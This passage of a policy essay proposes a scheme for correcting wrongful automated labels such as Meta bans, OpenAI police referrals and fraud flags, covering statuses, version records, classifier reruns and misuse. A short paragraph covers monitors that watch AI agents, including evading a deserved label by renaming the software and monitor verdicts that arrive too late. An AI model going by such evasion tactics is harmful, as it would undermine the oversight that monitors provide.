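Meta's users have had more trouble. In March 2026 the company flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, for fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees, but got the accounts back only when the *New York Times* intervened. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells both cases from that newspaper.

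In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a Facebook profile she had kept for 20 years. She pressed "appeal", and within minutes Meta told her the case was closed. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) cites Canadian press reports that she could reach only chatbots and never learned which rule she had supposedly broken.

Journalists look for appeals that failed, so these stories don't show how often appeals fail. Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and that older tools banned the accounts the *Times* asked about. But at Meta's size, even a low error rate affects many people. McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision* that the company disables billions of accounts a year, many of them rightly. If 0.1% of a billion bans were wrong, a million people would need an appeal that works.

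Meta's Oversight Board reviewed a permanent ban for the first time in June 2026. It upheld the ban because the account holder had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. More than 750 people had sent usable comments, many of them about their own lost accounts. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes users who could not appeal, never received a reason or could not download their own content. Some had opened a new account and lost that too, because Meta forbids banned users to return. The Board asked for written reasons, an explanation of the part that automation played, and human review in doubtful cases. It offered these as principles, not formal recommendations, and it still cannot take appeals from banned users.

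### Reports to the police

If OpenAI reports someone to the police by mistake, an appeal to the company might restore the account, but the police would still have the report. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. It gave no baseline for judging that number and plans regular reports from early 2027, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the company did not break the figure down, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people it reported meant any harm.

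OpenAI also faces pressure to report more people. In September, British Columbia sued the company for not telling the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges that OpenAI flagged the account in June 2025 and decided not to inform the police. No court has tested the claims or ever applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). If the province wins, a company will risk a large lawsuit whenever it fails to report a dangerous person, while a mistaken report will usually cost it little. The company would then have reason to report more doubtful cases, and more of its reports would be wrong.

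### Eight requirements

Each requirement in the table would have prevented a failure in one of these cases or in Ana's.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A named issuer that has the power to correct the entry | Ault could reach only chatbots that could not solve her problem |
| Personal data stay off the permanent record | Ana's account number stands beside "probable fraud" in twelve copies |
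| A provisional period before an entry becomes final | Discord's software banned people before an employee had looked at the image |
| Expiry | Ben's label outlasted the theft of his account by months |
| No effect on other organisations during a challenge | A lender refuses Ana while the payment company is still reading her invoice |
| A current status that every reader must check | A lender acts on the copy it saved in April |
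| Reversal of the decisions that followed | Meta users lost a second account because of a ban that may have been wrong |
| The version of the system on every entry | An issuer finds a fault but can't tell whose labels it caused |

A provisional period can conflict with safety. Meta reviewed the bullseye posts only after the journalist had complained to employees she knew, and the Oversight Board criticised Meta for leaving her in danger. A rule that gave every account holder two weeks before any action would have left her in danger for longer. The period should therefore delay only making the entry permanent and sharing it with others. Meta could still remove a threat within minutes, and the payment company could hold a suspicious transfer, before either told anyone else what it suspected. A report to the police about an imminent attack can't wait either, but it can state that no human has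 yet checked the verdict. The company can send a correction later.

The rule about challenges needs the same limit. A challenge should stop eleven other companies from acting on the label, but a man who threatens a journalist should not get his account back while Meta reviews the case.

Meta already lets penalties for minor violations expire. A strike against an account lapses after a year, and most violations bring no strike if the content is more than 90 days old. A permanent ban does far more damage but never lapses. The Oversight Board suggested a long but temporary suspension for serious cases with mitigating circumstances.

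Readers need a current status because entries go out of date, as Ben's did. Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues (2026), in *Distance from the Truth*, describe payment firms that treat a merchant's past verification as proof that the merchant still qualifies. They work for a company that sells verification technology, but their point doesn't depend on its product. The person an entry describes needs to see the status too. In September 2026 Discord announced that users can look up the age group its software has estimated for them from signals such as how old their account is. The Oversight Board wants similar pages for strikes and bans, and McConnell stresses that users must still be able to open them after losing the account.

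To reverse later decisions, the issuer has to know which ones relied on the label. Akhtar and Freeman propose that when a reviewer demotes a precedent, the software should flag for review every decision that relied on it. They have not built this part.

When a monitor watches an AI agent, the agent's owner is in Ana's position. An entry about an agent should record the versions of both the agent and the monitor, so that an owner who has repaired the agent can ask for a new verdict. The new version should have to pass a check first, because otherwise an owner could remove a deserved label by renaming the same software. It is also harder to tell what a wrong verdict caused. In the system Shaw tested, 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, were on record but arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting for them.

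### One faulty version, thousands of wrong labels

A faulty program repeats the same mistake for everyone with the same innocent feature, whereas a careless clerk makes a few different mistakes a day. The issuer can therefore correct the program's mistakes together, but only if it knows which entries the faulty version wrote.

The invented screening system from earlier issues 14,450 labels in a year, of which 9,950 are wrong. Suppose that version 4 of its classifier wrote them all, and that its developers then discover that this version treats many equal payments as suspicious even when a group is buying something together. This fault caused 6,000 of the wrong labels, and the other 3,950 are ordinary mistakes. Of the 4,500 thieves the system caught, 150 were caught only because of the fault, since their payments had no other suspicious feature.

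If the company waits for complaints, a tenth of the labelled people challenge their label. As before, reviewers clear 80% of the innocent challengers and mistakenly clear 10% of the thieves. Each review takes half an hour. The company could instead have its staff review all 14,450 labels with the same accuracy. Or it could repair the classifier, run version 5 on the data it stored for each label, and withdraw every label that version 5 would not have issued. The last row of the table combines this rerun with a review of the 8,300 labels that remain.

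| Method | Wrong labels withdrawn | Wrong labels left | Thieves' labels withdrawn | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for complaints | 796 | 9,154 | 45 | about 720 |
| Review every label | 7,960 | 1,990 | 450 | 7,225 |
| Rerun with version 5 | 6,000 | 3,950 | 150 | almost none |
| Rerun, then review the rest | 9,160 | 790 | 585 | 4,150 |

The rerun corrects seven and a half times as many wrong labels as complaints do, including those of people who never knew they had been labelled. The full review would probably work less well in practice than it does in the table. A reviewer who handles Ana's complaint has her invoice, but a reviewer who opens the file of someone who has not complained sees only the payments, and would have to write to that person and might not get an answer.

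Immediately withdrawing all 6,150 labels that version 5 rejects is better than having staff check them first, unless a thief without a label does about nine times as much harm as a label on an innocent person. With the same reviewers, checking would take 3,075 hours and would keep labels on 135 thieves and 1,200 innocent people. The company also has no good reason to defend a label that its own repaired classifier would not issue.

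The rerun should cover only people who already have a label. If the company ran version 5 on everyone, the correction would add new labels, some of them wrong.

Rerunning an old verdict also requires the old input data. An issuer that deletes payment records after six months but keeps labels for seven years can't rerun its verdicts for most of that time. A label should therefore expire no later than the data it was based on.

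The recorded version has to cover more than the model. Discord's two faults were in the step that chose between a pause and a ban and in the step that lifted the ban, not in the comparison of images. Akhtar and Freeman propose storing the versions of the model, its instructions and its glossary, along with the threshold that determines how closely a person looks at a case. A platform that issues bans should also store the version of the code that turns a verdict into a penalty.

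Complaints are still useful for detecting a faulty version. Suppose that people won 30 of every 100 challenges against version 3. The reviewers in the example would uphold 58 of the first 100 challenges against version 4, and the chance of that happening if the success rate had not changed is less than one in a million. At four challenges a day, the company would have those 100 challenges after 25 days, provided that people learned of their labels quickly. By then version 4 would have written about 1,000 labels instead of 14,450.

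An alarm is useful only if someone responds to it, and Meta's image bank kept removing the Colombian cartoon because nobody did. The company therefore needs a rule for when it knows of a fault but has no repaired version yet. It could leave all of version 4's labels in force or suspend them all, which would help 9,950 innocent people and 4,500 thieves. Suspending them is easier to defend because there are more than two wrong labels for every correct one. A company whose labels are mostly right could first review a random sample of a few hundred.

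### Statuses and measures

Five statuses are enough to meet the requirements. For each label, the ledger holds a cryptographic commitment, the issuer's signature and the version number. A separate list holds the status, and every member has to check it on the day it makes a decision, as browsers check for revoked certificates. The time limits in the table are examples.

| Status | What a lender finds | Who can set it | How it ends |
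|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional | Nothing | The issuer's software | A named employee confirms the label within 14 days, or it counts as withdrawn |
| Active | The label, the reason and the expiry date | That employee, after reading anything the person sent | It expires after 30 days unless an employee renews it |
| Disputed | Nothing | The person, by filing a challenge, or the issuer, when it finds a fault in a version | The issuer decides within ten working days, or the label counts as withdrawn |
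| Withdrawn | Nothing | The issuer, an outside reviewer, a regulator or a court | The issuer has told every recipient and they have reconsidered their decisions |
| Sealed | Nothing | An independent custodian, for withdrawn and expired labels | The custodian deletes the label when nobody can sue over it any more |

As with sealing, a lender gets the same answer for four of the five statuses as it would for a person who never had a label. A lender that compared today's list with last month's would learn little from a missing label, because many labels would expire every month.

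The issuer can't reactivate a withdrawn label. If it finds new evidence, it has to write a new entry and start again with a provisional period. When a person loses a challenge, the label becomes active again and the person can go to an outside reviewer. A second challenge must contain new evidence to suspend the label, which limits mass filing.

*Time to correction* would help show whether the scheme works. It should run from the day the issuer writes the wrong entry to the day the last known recipient applies the correction. In Ana's original case this was more than six months. If the clock started with her complaint, it would leave out the time before she knew about the label. Speed alone is a poor target, because Ault's appeal ended within minutes, so an auditor should also check a random sample of rejected challenges.

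The *share of copies corrected* is the number of recipients that applied the correction, divided by the number that had the label or something calculated from it. Suppose the lender and the marketplace update their files but the staffing agency ignores the notice. The payment company knows of only these three recipients, so it would report 67%. But the insurer also holds a score that includes the label, so the true share is 50%. The payment company could find some uncorrected copies by labelling an invented customer, withdrawing the label and checking which businesses still refuse that customer.

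*Reinsertions* are withdrawn labels that come back within a year because of the same events. A count of reinsertions should include labels from other members and labels with a different name. Constantin reports that Meta restored one influencer's account, banned him again days later on copyright grounds and then restored the account a second time. A measure that counted only repeats under the same rule would miss a case like his.

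### Ana's case under this scheme

On 3 March, version 4 labels Ana's account "probable fraud". The company writes the commitment to the ledger and sends her a message with a list of the payments and the name of the team responsible, telling her that proof of a lawful purpose would settle the matter. The company may hold her next large transfer, but the other eleven companies see nothing.

Ana sends the coach firm's invoice two days later, and the status changes to disputed. An employee calls the coach firm and withdraws the label on 9 March. The company adds the case to its list of cleared events, so next month's screening doesn't flag the same thirty payments again. In April the lender looks her up and finds nothing. The marketplace never adds 45 points to her score, and the staffing agency has no label to export.

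But if she misses the message, as many people in Michigan did, an employee who sees only the payments may confirm the label, which then becomes active. The lender refuses her a loan in April and tells her why, as a rule like the American one requires. She challenges the label the same day, and the company hides it from the list while checking her invoice. The company then withdraws the label, finds in the access log that the lender and the marketplace had read it, and asks the lender to reconsider the loan and the marketplace to recalculate her score. When the staffing agency looks her up in May, it finds no label.

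Suppose finally that Ana never hears of her label. The company notices that many challenges against version 4 succeed, finds the fault and reruns the classifier. Version 5 would not have flagged a group purchase, so the company withdraws the labels of Ana and the football coach on the same day. This helps Ana only if her label is one of the 6,000 that the fault caused. If it were an ordinary mistake, it would remain until an employee refused to renew it.

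### How people could misuse the power to correct

Thieves can file challenges too. If all 4,500 did and reviewers mistakenly cleared 10%, 450 would get clean records. Thieves who lost their challenges would still gain up to ten working days without a visible label, long enough to apply for a loan. The payment company can reduce the damage by keeping its own hold on the account during a challenge. It could also let an outside reviewer approve requests to keep a label visible when there is evidence of continuing theft, though approving every request would defeat the purpose of the rule.

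Attackers can also target the software that handles complaints. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. A chatbot can safely collect documents and mark an entry as disputed, but it should not withdraw a label on its own. The rerun does withdraw labels automatically, but the issuer starts it and uses data stored before anyone complained, so an attacker can't choose what the software reads.

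A thief might instead bribe an employee. *Two-party approval*, which requires a second person to agree to each withdrawal, makes this harder. Suppose two of a company's hundred reviewers take bribes and software picks the second reviewer at random. When one of the two handles a thief's case, the chance that the other has to approve it is 1 in 99. The protection disappears if the second reviewer approves everything without looking, and it is weak if both reviewers read the same summary. Lessard and colleagues make a similar point about background checks, where two providers that repeat one error from the same source don't confirm each other.

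Requiring two people to approve changes also slows down every honest correction. Akhtar and Freeman concede that requiring even one reviewer may delay changes that are harmless and easy to undo. They suggest that software might someday correct spelling mistakes without human approval, if it records the old text and a way to restore it.

The issuer might misuse the power to withdraw and seal labels. Suppose the payment company labels customers who have criticised it in public, and then hears that a regulator is coming. It could withdraw and seal all those labels in an afternoon and blame them on a classifier fault. Two-party approval within the company would not stop this, because both approvers work for it.

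One employee should be able to withdraw a label, since delay harms the person labeled and the company can write a new entry if the withdrawal was a mistake. Sealing and deletion hide evidence, so they should need approval from someone outside the company. That person must also be independent of the other members, who may all prefer that nobody looks closely at the ledger.

The other common answer is to log every correction, with the time, the person responsible and the reason. Ordinary software may not do this reliably. In the program that accompanies Akhtar and Freeman's paper, a second edit to an argument overwrites the first, and they say a real deployment would need an append-only log. The log also has to identify cases by commitments instead of names, or it would become a second list of accused people.

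A complete log shows that the company withdrew 300 labels and gave "classifier fault" as the reason, but not whether the reason was true. An auditor can test it by running versions 4 and 5 of the classifier on the stored payments, if the company still has them. If version 4 produces the labels and version 5 does not, the fault explains them. If neither version does, somebody added them by hand. This check works only for labels that came from the classifier, and an auditor can't detect a correction that the company should have made but never did.

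At an assumed €40 an hour, reviewing all 14,450 labels would also cost €289,000, or €20 per label. If the issuer has to pay, it has a reason to issue fewer doubtful labels, but also a reason to stop using the ledger and warn other companies informally, by e-mail or a shared spreadsheet. Those warnings would have no status, expiry date or version number, and Ana would have no way of finding out about them.
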